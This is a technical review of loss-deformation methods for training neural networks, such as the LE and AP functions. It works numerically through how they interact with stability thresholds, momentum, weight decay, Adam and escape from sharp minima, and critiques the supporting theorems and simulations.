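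Theorem 1 omits a term that matters for single batches even at a minimum of L, because their gradients are not zero there. Along the batch gradient, the curvature of the deformed batch loss is the original curvature multiplied by s(L_B), plus the omitted term g″(L_B)‖∇L_B‖². For example, if a batch has a loss of 0.1, a curvature of 20 along its gradient and a squared gradient length of 0.5, and g(L) = ln L, then Theorem 1 gives 10 × 20 = 200, but the correct value is 200 − 100 × 0.5 = 150. If batch sharpness also governs stability on deformed losses, which Andreyev and Beneventano did not test, the formula 2/(ηs) overstates how strongly a function like ln L limits the curvature.

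Andreyev and Beneventano also distinguish two kinds of oscillation, which respond differently to the larger steps that a larger slope factor produces. One comes purely from gradient noise and occurs even in flat regions. Larger steps widen it, and it then settles at the new width. The other comes from curvature that is too high for the step size, and it is specific to sharp regions. With this kind, larger steps make the loss surge and throw the weights out of the current valley.

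The extra loss caused by gradient noise is easy to calculate. Around a minimum of curvature a, if the gradient noise has variance ν, the weight fluctuates with variance ην/(a(2 − ηa)). A deformation with slope factor s replaces η with ηs. With a = 1 and η = 0.01, a slope factor of 10 raises the variance from 0.0050ν to 0.053ν. The average loss above the minimum rises by the same factor, about 10.5, even though the minimum is flat and stable.

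### Momentum

With momentum, training on g(L) is no longer the same as using a learning rate of ηs(L). Changing the learning rate rescales the whole step, including the contribution from past gradients, while the slope factor s(L) scales only the newest gradient. Older gradients keep the factors they had when they were computed.

Suppose the gradient is constant at 1, ρ is 0.9 and the velocity has reached its steady value of 10. If the slope factor then jumps from 1 to 10, the velocity rises to 19 on the first step and takes 21 steps in all to reach 90% of its new steady value of 100. Multiplying the learning rate by 10 would have had its full effect immediately. This delay hardly matters for slow changes in the loss, but it smooths out differences in slope factor between one batch and the next.

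With momentum, deforming the loss can also change the direction of a step. Chen and colleagues extend an argument about a single weight to many weights by noting that steps on the original and deformed losses from the same point lie on one line. This is true of plain gradient descent, but not generally with momentum. If the old velocity contributes (9, 0) and the new gradient is (0, 1), the original step points along (9, 1), about 6 degrees from the old direction. With a slope factor of 10, the step points along (9, 10), about 48 degrees away. Chen and colleagues used momentum of 0.9 for all the networks in their experiments.

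They used momentum in Nesterov's form, which evaluates the gradient slightly ahead of the current weights and so lowers the stability threshold. Cohen and colleagues derive a threshold of (2 + 2ρ)/((1 + 2ρ)η) for full-batch gradients. With ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, this is 13.6, compared with 20 for plain gradient descent. A slope factor of 10 reduces the 13.6 to 1.36.

### Weight decay

Weight decay is normally applied outside g, so a larger slope factor makes it weaker relative to the loss gradient. For the group's ResNet-20, with λ = 0.0005, a slope factor of 10 shifts the balance between the two as much as cutting λ to 0.00005 would. Keeping the original balance would require putting the penalty inside g or multiplying λ by s(L) at every step.

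Batch normalisation, which standard ResNets use, complicates this further. It rescales each convolutional layer's output to a standard mean and spread, so multiplying all the layer's weights by a positive constant does not change what the network computes. Only the direction of the weights matters, so a step is best measured by the angle it turns them.

Let r be the length of the layer's weight vector. The gradient is at right angles to the weights and has length G/r, where G depends only on their direction. A step therefore increases r² by η²s²G²/r², while weight decay reduces it by about 2ηλr². The two effects balance when

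r⁴ = ηs²G²/(2λ)

Each step turns the weights by an angle of about ηsG/r². At the balanced value of r, this angle is √(2ηλ), which does not depend on the slope factor s. A larger s makes the weights grow until the angle is as small as before. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the angle is 0.01 radians with or without a deformation.

With these settings, the cancellation develops over about 1/(4ηλ) = 5,000 steps of plain SGD, or 13 epochs of CIFAR-10. Momentum of 0.9 shortens this to little more than one epoch. When the learning rate falls to 0.01 and then to 0.001, the adjustment takes ten and then a hundred times as long. In layers with batch normalisation, a deformation can therefore lose much of its effect early in training, when the learning rate is high, but keep it towards the end.

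### Adam

Adam, a widely used alternative to SGD, cancels the slope factor more directly. It keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If every gradient is 10 times as large, the numerator and denominator are both 10 times as large, so the step is the same. Normalised gradient descent, which divides the gradient by its own length, removes any positive slope factor completely and at once.

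In Adam the cancellation is only approximate because, with the usual settings, the average of the gradients covers roughly the last 10 steps and the average of their squares roughly the last 1,000. Suppose again that the gradient is constant and the slope factor jumps from 1 to 10. The step grows to about five times its normal size after 20 steps, falls back to 1.25 times after 1,000, and is within 3% of normal after 3,000. A sudden change in the loss therefore has a brief effect, and a slow decline over many epochs has almost none. Adam does not cancel the different weights that g gives to different batches, because they change from step to step.

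The slope factor's effect on weight decay again depends on where the decay enters the step. If the program adds the decay to the gradient before Adam rescales the sum, a large slope factor makes the decay relatively weaker, as with SGD. AdamW, a common variant, shrinks the weights in a separate operation, and Adam's rescaling cancels the slope factor in the rest of the step, so the balance between the decay and the gradient update hardly changes. The September preprint's algorithm supports both Adam and momentum, but all of its classifiers used momentum SGD, so their results do not carry over to networks trained with Adam.

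## Which loss levels to make steeper and which to make flatter

Designing a deformation means choosing how the slope factor varies with the loss. A factor above 1 makes the surface steeper and the steps longer, and a factor below 1 does the opposite.

### Steepness as a clue to sharpness

During training, the program has only the current loss and gradient, so it cannot measure the sharpness of the minimum that the weights are heading for. *Deforming the Loss Surface to Affect the Behaviour of the Optimizer* argues that the length of the gradient is informative about that sharpness only when the loss is low. The paper illustrates this with a drawing of one loss curve that splits into several on its way down. Above a loss of 4, the branches are equally steep, although they end in minima of very different sharpness. Below a loss of 1, the steeper branches lead to the sharper minima. One sentence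 in the paper states the low-loss relation backwards, but the drawing and the rest of the argument make clear that this is a slip.

The low-loss claim is exact on a parabola. If L = ax²/2, where a is the curvature, the slope at loss L has size √(2aL). At a loss of 0.1, the slope has size 1 if the curvature is 5 and 2 if the curvature is 20.

The calculation assumes that the minimum loss is zero. If the minimum is 0.05, a slope of 1 at a loss of 0.1 means a curvature of 10, not 5. With many weights, the gradient is an even weaker clue to the curvature, because its squared length divided by 2L is an average of the curvatures, each weighted by how much its direction contributes to the current loss. A very sharp direction that contributes almost nothing to the loss has almost no effect on the gradient.

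The slope factor depends only on the loss, so at a given loss a deformation scales steep and shallow steps in the same proportion. Longer steps can separate sharp minima from flat ones low in a basin, where they overshoot if the basin is sharp and converge if it is flat. Higher up, where the paths to both kinds of minimum look alike, longer steps don't favor either.

### Three zones of loss

The 2024 paper by Chen, Jin and Shang on reshaping the loss landscape divides loss levels into three zones. It makes the landscape steeper at low losses and flatter at high and ultralow ones.

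Flattening the loss where it is high slows training somewhat but loses no useful selection, because longer steps there do little to select a minimum and may raise the loss further. Steepening the loss where it is low should drive the weights out of sharp basins. At ultralow loss, flattening helps weights that have reached a good basin, because they need short steps to converge. The September preprint had been milder in this last zone, only sometimes returning it to roughly its original steepness.

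The weak point is the ultralow zone, because the slowdown starts at a given loss whether or not the surrounding basin is flat. A network that reaches an ultralow loss in a sharp basin therefore slows down and stays there. *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation* (2022), a study of loss surfaces with structure at several scales, reports a related problem with ordinary schedules, in which networks generalise worse if the learning rate falls too early.

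### The AP and LE families

The group suggests choosing the slope factor first and integrating it to get g, or writing g down directly. Its two families from 2020 are AP, which is built on the arctangent and a power, and LE, which is built on a logarithm and an exponential:

AP(a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄): g(L) = a₁ (arctan(a₂L))^a₃ + a₄L

LE(e₁, e₂): g(L) = e₁ ln(eᴸ − e₂)

Their slope factors are

AP: s(L) = a₁a₂a₃ (arctan(a₂L))^(a₃−1) / (1 + a₂²L²) + a₄

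LE: s(L) = e₁ eᴸ / (eᴸ − e₂)

In AP, the arctangent levels off as the loss grows, so its term steepens the loss only at low and moderate values, and a₄ sets the factor at high loss. In LE, the factor is e₁/(1 − e₂P), where P = e^(−L) is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network assigns to the correct classes. With LE(1, 0.9), the factor is 1.8 when P is 0.5 and 9.2 when P is 0.99, so LE lengthens the steps more as the network becomes more confident in the correct classes.

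The table compares one function from each family. The threshold columns give the stability threshold, 2/(ηs), at a learning rate of 0.1.

| Loss L | LE(1, 0.9): slope factor | LE(1, 0.9): threshold | AP(18/π, 1, 2, 1): slope factor | AP(18/π, 1, 2, 1): threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 9.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 9.1 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 13.4 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
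| 4 | 1.02 | 19.7 | 1.9 | 10.6 |

LE(1, 0.9) is steepest where the loss is lowest, and there it makes a minimum of curvature 5 unstable. AP(18/π, 1, 2, 1) doesn't change the stability of a zero-loss minimum, because its factor there is 1. The factor peaks at 5.7, at a loss of about 0.77, and AP rules out minima of curvature 5 at losses between 0.29 and 1.73.

The AP function slows training at the end, as advised, but LE(1, 0.9) does not. This difference comes from the exponent a₃ and does not hold for the whole AP family. With a₃ = 1, the arctangent term is steepest at zero. AP(10, 1, 1, 1), which the group used for two networks on CIFAR-10, has a factor of 11 at zero and a threshold of 1.8.

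### Bouncing instead of leaving

The weights do not always leave an unstable minimum. The earlier example of a bouncing weight used the function LE(1, 0.9), a learning rate of 0.1 and the original loss L = 2.5x², which has a curvature of 5. Each step therefore multiplies x by 1 − 0.5s(L).

Close to the minimum the multiplier is −4, so the swings grow. The factor s falls as the loss rises, and it reaches 4 where eᴸ = 1.2, at x = ±0.27. There the multiplier is −1, so the step flips the weight's sign without changing its size. Swings therefore grow below a loss of 0.18 and shrink above it.

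The weight may end up bouncing between 0.27 and −0.27 and escape only basins shallower than 0.18. *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation* proves a similar result for a single weight. If the loss curve is convex and symmetric and its curvature falls with distance from the minimum, gradient descent with too large a learning rate ends up bouncing between two mirror-image points from almost any start.

The LE surface breaks the convexity condition. The deformed parabola is convex up to a loss of 0.14 and again above 0.98, but not in between, and the reversal point lies in the gap. The bounce at 0.27 is therefore unstable, and a weight that starts near it drifts away:

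| Step | Weight x | Original loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.260 | 0.17 |
| 1 | −0.282 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.256 | 0.16 |
| 3 | −0.287 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.217 | 0.12 |
| 11 | −0.326 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 0.172 | 0.07 |
| 17 | −0.352 | 0.31 |

The swings become lopsided and approach the cycle described earlier, between −0.353 and 0.165. A weight that starts closer to the minimum also never reaches a loss above about 0.31, so the relevant depth is 0.31, not 0.18. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) describes the general pattern at the edge of stability, where gradient descent nearly reverses its step at each iteration and the centre of the swings moves away from the minimum as they widen. Here the centre moves from 0 to −0.094.

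Repeating the calculation for other curvatures gives a rough idea of which basins the weight can leave. Without the deformation, gradient descent would settle in any of them.

| Curvature | Multiplier near the minimum, original loss | Multiplier near the minimum, LE(1, 0.9) | Where the weight ends up with LE(1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | At the minimum |
| 3 | 0.7 | −2 | Bouncing at a loss of 0.06 |
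| 5 | 0.5 | −4 | Bouncing between losses of 0.07 and 0.31 |
| 10 | 0 | −9 | Bouncing between losses of 0.05 and 1.8 |

The weight escapes a basin of curvature 5 if the loss at the rim is below about 0.31, and a basin of curvature 10 if it is below about 1.8. These are estimates, because a real basin stops being a parabola before its rim. In a deeper basin, the weight stays inside but keeps bouncing. With a curvature of 5, the original loss then averages 0.19, whereas plain training would have brought it to zero.

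The main drawback of steepening low losses is that the weight cannot reach the bottom of the sharp basin and may not be able to leave it. Once the schedule cuts the learning rate, which raises the threshold, the weight settles at the same sharp minimum that plain training would have found.

With more than one weight, the bouncing can still be useful. *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation* considers a valley whose loss is f(h(x)y), where x runs along the valley, y runs across it, and a smaller h means a flatter valley. While y bounces between the walls, each step changes x by −2y² times the gradient of ln h, which moves the weights towards the flatter part of the valley. The drift slows and stops once the valley is flat enough for the chosen learning rate. The derivation assumes a symmetric bounce. At a learning rate of 0.1, LE(1, 0.9) produces a symmetric bounce only for curvatures between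 2 and about 4.3 or between about 13 and 20.

With AP(18/π, 1, 2, 1) in the same parabola of curvature 5, a weight that starts at a loss below 0.29 sinks to the minimum. One that starts at 0.5 jumps repeatedly, reaching a loss as high as 2.81, before it lands at 0.24 and converges. One that starts at 1.0 jumps to 3.06, then lands at 0.11 and converges. This function can carry a weight over a rim as high as 2 or 3, far higher than LE(1, 0.9) can at this curvature. But it can't move a weight out once its loss has fallen below 0.29, even though the curvature there is the same.

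The September preprint reports the same trade-off in a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-100. AP(10, 1, 2, 1), whose slope factor peaks at 9.2, gave a flatter loss curve around the final weights than AP(18/π, 1, 2, 1), but a higher training loss and lower test accuracy. Its explanation is that the optimiser may jump to regions of large loss when the surface is too steep.

### Functions that break the rule

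When e₂ is 1 or more, LE is undefined for any loss up to ln e₂. At e₂ = 1 this excludes only a loss of exactly zero, and LE(1, 1) equals −ln(P/(1 − P)), the negative log-odds of P, which falls without limit as P approaches 1. LE(1, 1.9), which the group used for PreResNet-18 on ImageNet, is undefined for losses up to 0.64. The September preprint defends such settings on the grounds that training loss does not reach zero in practice (its lowest value is around 1 for ResNet-18 on ImageNet) and that the learning rate is usually small by the time the loss gets low.

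However, the loss of a single batch can fall well below the average. Suppose the average is 1 and the losses of single images have a standard deviation of 1.3. In batches of 256, the batch loss has a standard deviation of 0.08, so the limit of 0.64 is about 4.4 standard deviations below the average. If batch losses follow a normal distribution, about one batch in 200,000 falls below the limit. The group's ImageNet runs had 150,000 batches after the last cut in the learning rate. Because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined, a single such batch can turn every weight into an invalid value, even with a small learning rate.

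**Half the squared loss.** The function ½L² has a slope factor of L, so it steepens every loss above 1 and flattens every loss below it. At a learning rate of 0.1, its stability threshold rises from 4.3 at a loss of 4.61, where a network with 100 classes starts, to 200 at a loss of 0.1. Almost any low-loss minimum therefore becomes stable, however sharp. The group included the function as a counterexample, and the ResNet-20 trained with it ended in a sharper minimum and scored slightly lower than the undeformed network.

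That seems to support steepening low losses, but the accuracy results are less clear. AP(5, 1, 2, 1) follows the rule and had the same test accuracy as ½L².

**A function that mostly flattens.** AP(1.5, 0.7, 1, 0) simplifies to 1.5 arctan(0.7L), with a slope factor of 1.05/(1 + 0.49L²). It breaks the group's own definition of the family, which requires all four coefficients to be positive. Its effect is close to the opposite of LE(1, 0.9):

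| Loss L | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope factor | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

This deformation steepens the loss surface by at most 5%, and only at losses below 0.32. The group still chose it for EfficientNet-B1, a compact convolutional network, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100 the effective learning rate would start at about 0.009 and rise towards the nominal 0.1 as the loss fell.

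That resembles warm-up, the common practice of starting with a small learning rate and raising it over the first part of training. Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021), in *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, found that warm-up can stabilise training as much as batch normalisation. They conclude that successful settings let the weights avoid or escape sharp regions early in training, and so reach flatter regions that tolerate a higher learning rate. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024) distinguishes two ways in which warm-up lowers sharpness. Small early steps allow the natural fall in sharpness that some networks show at the start. Later, the rising learning rate can cross the stability threshold, which temporarily raises the loss and forces the sharpness down.

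Unlike an ordinary warm-up, a deformation of this kind has the advantage of shortening the next steps when an unstable step raises the loss. If the loss rises from 1 to 2.30, for example, the slope factor falls from 0.70 to 0.29. But because a₄ is 0, the factor has no floor. At a loss of 20 it is 0.005, so one very bad step could leave the weights almost stuck.

If this function does help EfficientNet-B1, a gentler start explains the gain better than an escape from sharp minima at low loss. The September preprint compares its functions with other learning rates only for ResNet-20, and only with fixed multiples of the original schedule, not with a warm-up.

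### Checks before training

A few short calculations can rule out an unsuitable function before any network is trained:

1. Estimate the lowest loss that any single batch will reach, and confirm that g is defined there and has a positive, finite slope factor. For LE, ln e₂ should lie well below that loss.
2. Multiply the learning rate by the slope factor at the starting loss, ln K for K classes. LE(1, 0.9) raises the starting rate by 10% with ten classes and by 1% with 100. AP(18/π, 1, 2, 1) multiplies it by 3.1 and 1.7. This could be one reason why the group's four ResNet and PreResNet models used LE on CIFAR-10 and AP on CIFAR-100, though the preprint does not give one.
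3. Calculate 2/(ηs) for each phase of the learning-rate schedule, at the losses expected in that phase. These thresholds assume full-batch gradient descent without momentum, so they are only a guide.
4. Choose a curvature a to exclude, and repeat x ← (1 − ηs(L)a)x on the parabola L = ax²/2 until the pattern is clear. The highest loss reached shows roughly how deep a basin the weight can leave. With LE(1, e₂), the step reverses the weight at a loss of ln(e₂/(1 − ηa/2)), but the swings can go well above that.
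5. Compare the zones with the losses the network will actually reach. ResNet-18 on ImageNet used LE(1, 0.5), which has a slope factor of only 1.2 at a loss of 1, so it hardly changed the surface. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class, has a similar effect. With 1,000 classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the loss cannot fall below about 1.01, and the slope factor of LE(1, 0.9) never exceeds 1.5.

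These checks cannot pick the best function. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, the group tried AP(a₁, 1, 2, 1) with a₁ at 5, 18/π (about 5.73) and 6. The peak slope factors are 5.1, 5.7 and 5.9, yet the middle setting beat both neighbours by about one percentage point in test accuracy. The reasoning about loss levels does not predict such a gap between nearly identical functions.

The group used 11 different functions across 17 network-dataset pairs. With ResNet-20, for example, it used LE(1, 0.9) on CIFAR-10 and AP(18/π, 1, 2, 1) on CIFAR-100. In the September preprint, the group says it could not find a single function that worked well in every situation, and attributes this to the trade-off between flatness and training loss and to the complexity of the loss surface.

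## Do the arguments show that flatter minima are reached?

The advice to steepen low losses depends on the claim that longer steps there lead gradient descent to flatter minima. Chen and colleagues support this claim with a 2020 theorem and a 2026 argument about gradient noise. Arora and colleagues prove a version of the claim for the square root of the loss, under conditions that ordinary training does not meet.

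### A basin between two peaks

The theorem in *Deforming the Loss Surface to Affect the Behaviour of the Optimizer* covers plain gradient descent on a single weight. The loss curve has one minimum between two peaks a distance W apart, and the weight starts between the peaks. If it is still between them after a step, the slope of the original loss where that step began was at most

W / (ηs)

where s is the slope factor at that point. The proof is short. A step has length ηs times the slope. A weight to the left of the minimum moves right, and it passes the right-hand peak if the step is longer than the distance to that peak, which is less than W. The same holds in mirror image on the other side. With W = 1 and η = 0.1, a weight that stays inside never meets a slope above 10 without a deformation, or above 2 with a slope factor of 5.

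The inequality is correct, but it bounds the slope using the width of the basin, not the curvature at the minimum, so a sharp minimum can satisfy it. Take L = 0.5 ln cosh(10x), a V with a rounded tip, and suppose the curve turns over into peaks near −1 and 1. The curvature at the tip is 50, far above the stability threshold of 20 at η = 0.1. But the slope never exceeds 5, and the theorem allows slopes up to 20. Gradient descent on the original loss ends up bouncing between −0.25 and 0.25. With a constant slope factor of 2, the theorem allows slopes up to 10, and the weight bounces between −0.5 and 0.5 without leaving the basin.

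A flat minimum can also violate the inequality. The curve L = 40x⁴, with peaks near −0.5 and 0.5, has zero curvature at its minimum but steep walls. At η = 0.1 the theorem allows slopes up to 10. At −0.4 the slope has size 10.2, and a gradient step moves the weight to 0.62, outside the basin.

Chen and colleagues infer flatness from slopes using two assumptions. The first is that near a minimum, a gentler slope means a flatter surface, and that this holds more reliably closer to the minimum. The second is that the points the weight visits are representative, so if none of them is steep, the basin probably has no steep parts.

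The assumption about slopes is most reliable close to a minimum, but slopes there are small whatever the curvature, so the limit W/(ηs) rules out almost nothing. The limit matters high on the walls, where the slope is a poor guide to the curvature at the bottom. The assumption about visited points has a similar weakness, because a weight that settles spends most of its steps near the bottom.

On a parabola that extends to both peaks, the steepest slope is aW/2, where a is the curvature. This slope stays within the limit only if a ≤ 2/(ηs), which is again the stability threshold. So the theorem gives the right answer on a parabola, but the stability calculation gives it more directly and without the theorem's assumptions.

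The theorem also does not cover what happens after the weight leaves a sharp basin. The weight could land in a sharper one. To end somewhere flat, it has to keep leaving sharp basins and reach a flat one before the schedule cuts the learning rate.

For many weights, Chen and colleagues apply the theorem to a slice of the loss surface along the current gradient, which is an ordinary curve, and take a new slice at each step. Each slice can look quite different from the basin around it. For L = ½x² + 10y² at the point (1, 0.01), the curvature along the gradient is 1.7, although the sharpness is 20. Gradient descent can also pass a peak on the slice without leaving the basin, since the basin may continue in another direction. One-step results about different curves therefore do not establish a result about the minimum where training ends.

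### Simulations with two weights

The September preprint also tests the idea on three artificial surfaces, each with two weights.

| | Surface with narrow and broad pits | Surface with many minima | Wavy surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | One, at (−9.5, −10) | 100, random between −10 and 10 | One, at (−6, 11) |
| Optimiser | Momentum 0.9, learning rate 0.02, 400 steps | Plain gradient descent, learning rate 0.2, cut tenfold at steps 150 and 225, 300 steps | Momentum 0.9, learning rate 0.02, 100 steps |
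| Function | AP(10, 1, 1, 1) | LE(1, 0.99) | Probably LE(1, 0.9), misprinted |
| Result on the original loss | Stays in the sharp minimum | Larger Hessian eigenvalues | Loss 0.005, sharp in one direction |
| Result on the deformed loss | Leaves the sharp minimum | Smaller Hessian eigenvalues | Loss 0.0000119, flat in all directions |

Chen and colleagues measured the eigenvalues on the original surface in both cases, which is the right comparison. The simulation with 100 random starts is the most informative, because a single starting point could be lucky.

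The surfaces make the task easy, though. The surface with narrow and broad pits is a product of two functions, one for each weight, and each function has a narrow pit at −5 and a broad one at 4. The narrow pit is about 300 times as sharply curved. On the surface with many minima, the curvature is about 13 along one or both axes at a sharp minimum and at most about 1 at a flat one. Near zero loss, LE(1, 0.99) has a slope factor of 100, so its stability thresholds in the three phases of the schedule are about 0.1, 1 and 10. A sharp minimum with a loss near zero is therefore unstable in all three phases. Without the deformation, the thresholds are 10, 100 and 1,000, and every sharp minimum is stable after the first learning-rate cut.

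The three simulations support the claim that large steps let gradient descent escape narrow minima. But none includes a run on the original loss with a larger learning rate or a later learning-rate cut, so they cannot separate the effect of a loss-dependent slope factor from the effect of large steps in general.

### Escape times under gradient noise

Gradient noise can carry the weights out of a minimum that they would never leave with exact gradients. In *Vertical Deformation Mapping*, Chen and colleagues claim that a deformation exponentially reduces the time to escape a sharp minimum under noise and momentum. They base this on diffusion theory, which treats the weights like a particle that random kicks push around a landscape. Hendrik Kramers calculated in 1940 how long such a particle takes to get over a barrier, and Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020) adapted the calculation to SGD in *A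 Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*.

Their main addition concerns the size of the kicks. Near a minimum, the variance of the noise in a mini-batch gradient is roughly H/B, where H is the Hessian and B the batch size, so the noise is strongest in the sharpest directions. They checked this on a three-layer network trained on MNIST and found a correlation of up to 0.999 between the entries of the two matrices. The mean escape time is then

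τ = (2π/|b|) × exp[ (2BΔL/η) × (r/a + (1 − r)/|b|) ]

Here ΔL is the height of the barrier, a is the curvature at the minimum along the escape direction, and b is the (negative) curvature at the lowest point of the rim. The number r lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the path. Time τ is the number of steps multiplied by η.

The curvature appears in the exponent because the noise depends on the curvature. If the noise had the same strength everywhere, the exponent would be the barrier height divided by that strength, and the curvature would affect only the factor in front of the exponential.

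To see what a deformation does, suppose the slope factor s is constant throughout the basin. Every mini-batch gradient, including its noise, becomes s times as long, so training is the same as SGD on the original loss with a learning rate of ηs. If the curvatures at the minimum and the rim have the same size a, the number of steps needed to escape is

steps = (2π/(ηsa)) × exp[ 2BΔL/(ηsa) ]

Keeping η and substituting the deformed barrier sΔL and the deformed curvature sa into the formula for τ would wrongly cancel s in the exponent. The formula relies on the rule that the variance of the gradient noise equals curvature divided by B, which would multiply the variance only by s, whereas multiplying gradients by s multiplies their variance by s².

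The table uses η = 0.1, B = 128 and ΔL = 0.02.

| Curvature a | Steps to escape, s = 1 | Steps to escape, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 trillion | 5.7 million |
| 4 | 5.7 million | 4,700 |
| 8 | 4,700 | 96 |

A run of 250 epochs on CIFAR-10 has 97,750 steps. Without a deformation, the weights would leave the minimum of curvature 8 during the run, but not the other two. With a slope factor of 2, they would also leave the minimum of curvature 4. So the claim of an exponential reduction is right, and the effect is useful in a run of this length.

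But the escape time falls even more at flat minima. Doubling the steps divides the escape time by 49 at curvature 8 and by about 720,000 at curvature 2. Xie and colleagues show that in the long run SGD spends time in each valley in proportion to the time needed to escape it. By that measure, the deformation weakens the preference for flat minima. It helps only because training stops long before the weights would leave the flat ones.

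All of this would be equally true of a higher learning rate. The difference comes from letting s vary with the loss. In one dimension, extending the derivation replaces the factor 1/s in the exponent with the average of 1/s over the losses from the bottom of the basin to the rim. For LE(1, 0.9), this gives the following equivalent constant slope factors:

| Loss at the minimum | Loss at the rim | Equivalent slope factor |
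|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 9.2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.5 |

A loss-dependent slope factor therefore favors escape from shallow basins at low loss. If a sharp and a flat minimum have the same loss at the bottom and at the rim, the factor distinguishes between them no better than a higher learning rate would. Its advantage over a higher learning rate is that steps are shorter early in training, when the loss is high.

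The diffusion theory of Xie and colleagues also assumes that the noise is small, that the weights reach a rough equilibrium inside the basin before they leave, and that the surface is close to quadratic at the minimum and at the rim. It treats training as continuous motion, an approximation that fails when steps become unstable. At η = 0.1 and a curvature of 8, this happens when the slope factor s reaches 2.5. LE(1, 0.9) exceeds that value at every loss below about 0.4, so at such a minimum the weights overshoot even without noise, and the escape-time formula no longer applies.

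Xie and colleagues tested the formula on an artificial function with ten weights and on small networks, including two-layer networks with ten units per layer. They simulated each escape 100 times. The logarithm of the escape rate followed the predicted straight lines for sharpness, batch size and learning rate. On the artificial function, the correlation was above 0.99.

The evidence for sharpness is weaker than it looks, though. The sharpness experiment changed the sharpness by a factor k by multiplying every weight by √k before computing the loss. Gradient descent on this rescaled loss is exactly equivalent to gradient descent on the original loss with a learning rate k times as large. The experiment therefore repeats the learning-rate experiment in different units and does not compare different minima on one loss surface.

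Adding momentum changes the argument little. *Vertical Deformation Mapping* cites *Adaptive Inertia* by Xie, Wang and colleagues (2020), which extends the theory to momentum and Adam. With momentum ρ, the exponent is multiplied by 1 − ρ, so momentum of 0.9 at a learning rate of 0.01 gives the same exponent, and the same preference for flat minima, as plain SGD at 0.1. If the slope factor changes slowly, it still multiplies the learning rate.

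Xie and colleagues find that the exponent in Adam's escape time depends on 1/√a, instead of 1/a as for SGD, so Adam distinguishes less between sharp and flat minima. Adam also cancels a constant slope factor, so a deformation whose slope factor is constant within the basin would not shorten the escape.

### The edge of stability

Textbook analyses of gradient descent keep the learning rate η below 2 divided by the sharpness, which guarantees that each step lowers the loss. At the edge of stability, where Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness stays near 2/η, this guarantee no longer holds. The loss goes up and down from step to step but still falls over longer periods.

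The sharpness stops rising because the weights have begun to bounce between the walls of a valley, which moves them towards its flatter part, as in the valley described in *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*. The gradient pulls the weights in that direction only when they are on the walls, because on the floor it has no component along the valley.

Without deformation, the sharpness levels off around the edge of stability, 2/η. A deformation moves this edge to 2/(ηs), and for a function like LE(1, 0.9) the edge drops as the loss falls. The sharpness would then have to fall during training too. This is a plausible way for loss deformation to work, and unlike the basin theorem, it involves curvature directly. But it would take a proof to show that the weights follow the edge down instead of just bouncing.

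### The square root of the loss

Arora and colleagues give such a proof for gradient descent on √L, where L has a minimum value of zero. They rely on no minimum of √L being stable, because the slope factor 1/(2√L) in the Hessian formula for g(L) grows without limit as L approaches zero. For example, L = x² + y² has curvature 2 in every direction. Its square root is the distance r from the origin, which forms a cone with curvature 1/r around its axis. At η = 0.1, this curvature exceeds the stability threshold 2/η = 20 when r is below 0.05, so gradient descent cannot settle at the tip.

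The paper illustrates the result with L = (1 + x²)y². Every point with y = 0 is a minimum with zero loss, and the sharpness there is 2(1 + x²), so the flattest minimum is at x = 0. Plain gradient descent on L with a learning rate of 0.1 can settle at any of these minima with sharpness below 20.

On √L, each step moves y towards the floor by η√(1 + x²), however close the floor is. Once y is small, the weight jumps across the floor at every step, and x is multiplied by about 1 − η²/2 each time. x therefore halves about every 139 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, and about every 13,900 steps at 0.01.

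The general theorem describes two phases:

1. Gradient descent closely follows the path of gradient flow on L until it is within a distance of order η from the set of minima. This takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η.
2. It then oscillates across the set of minima along the sharpest direction while drifting along the set in the direction that lowers the sharpness. This takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η².

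The oscillation ends up in the sharpest direction because oscillations in the other directions die out. Let a₁ be the largest curvature. In a symmetric bounce, the multiplier in the sharpest direction is −1, and in a direction of smaller curvature a it is 1 − 2a/a₁, which is between −1 and 1. The drift in one step is η²/8 times the gradient of the sharpness along the set of minima. In the toy example that gradient is 4x, so the drift is η²x/2, as above.

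The drawback is that the loss never reaches zero. In the toy example, the values of √L at two consecutive steps add up to η times half the sharpness. (The theorem as printed gives η times the whole sharpness, which the toy example contradicts.) At x = 2 and η = 0.1, the sharpness is 10, and a symmetric bounce leaves a loss of 0.0625, compared with 0.0025 at x = 0. Cutting the learning rate tenfold lowers the remaining loss a hundredfold but also slows the drift per step a hundredfold.

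They prove the same two phases for normalised gradient descent, whose steps all have length η. This method is not a loss deformation, because its learning rate depends on the length of the gradient. It drifts down the logarithm of the sharpness, and at x = 2 in the toy example it drifts a fifth as fast as gradient descent on √L.

### From the theorem to real training

The theorem requires several conditions:

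- The learning rate must be sufficiently small, with no value given for how small.
- Every gradient comes from the full training set.
- The loss has four continuous derivatives, which rules out networks with ReLU.
- The minima form a smooth surface with zero loss, with the same number of curved directions at every point.
- The largest Hessian eigenvalue is strictly larger than the second-largest.
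- The weights start the oscillating phase in a suitable position, and a tiny amount of random noise disturbs them at intervals.

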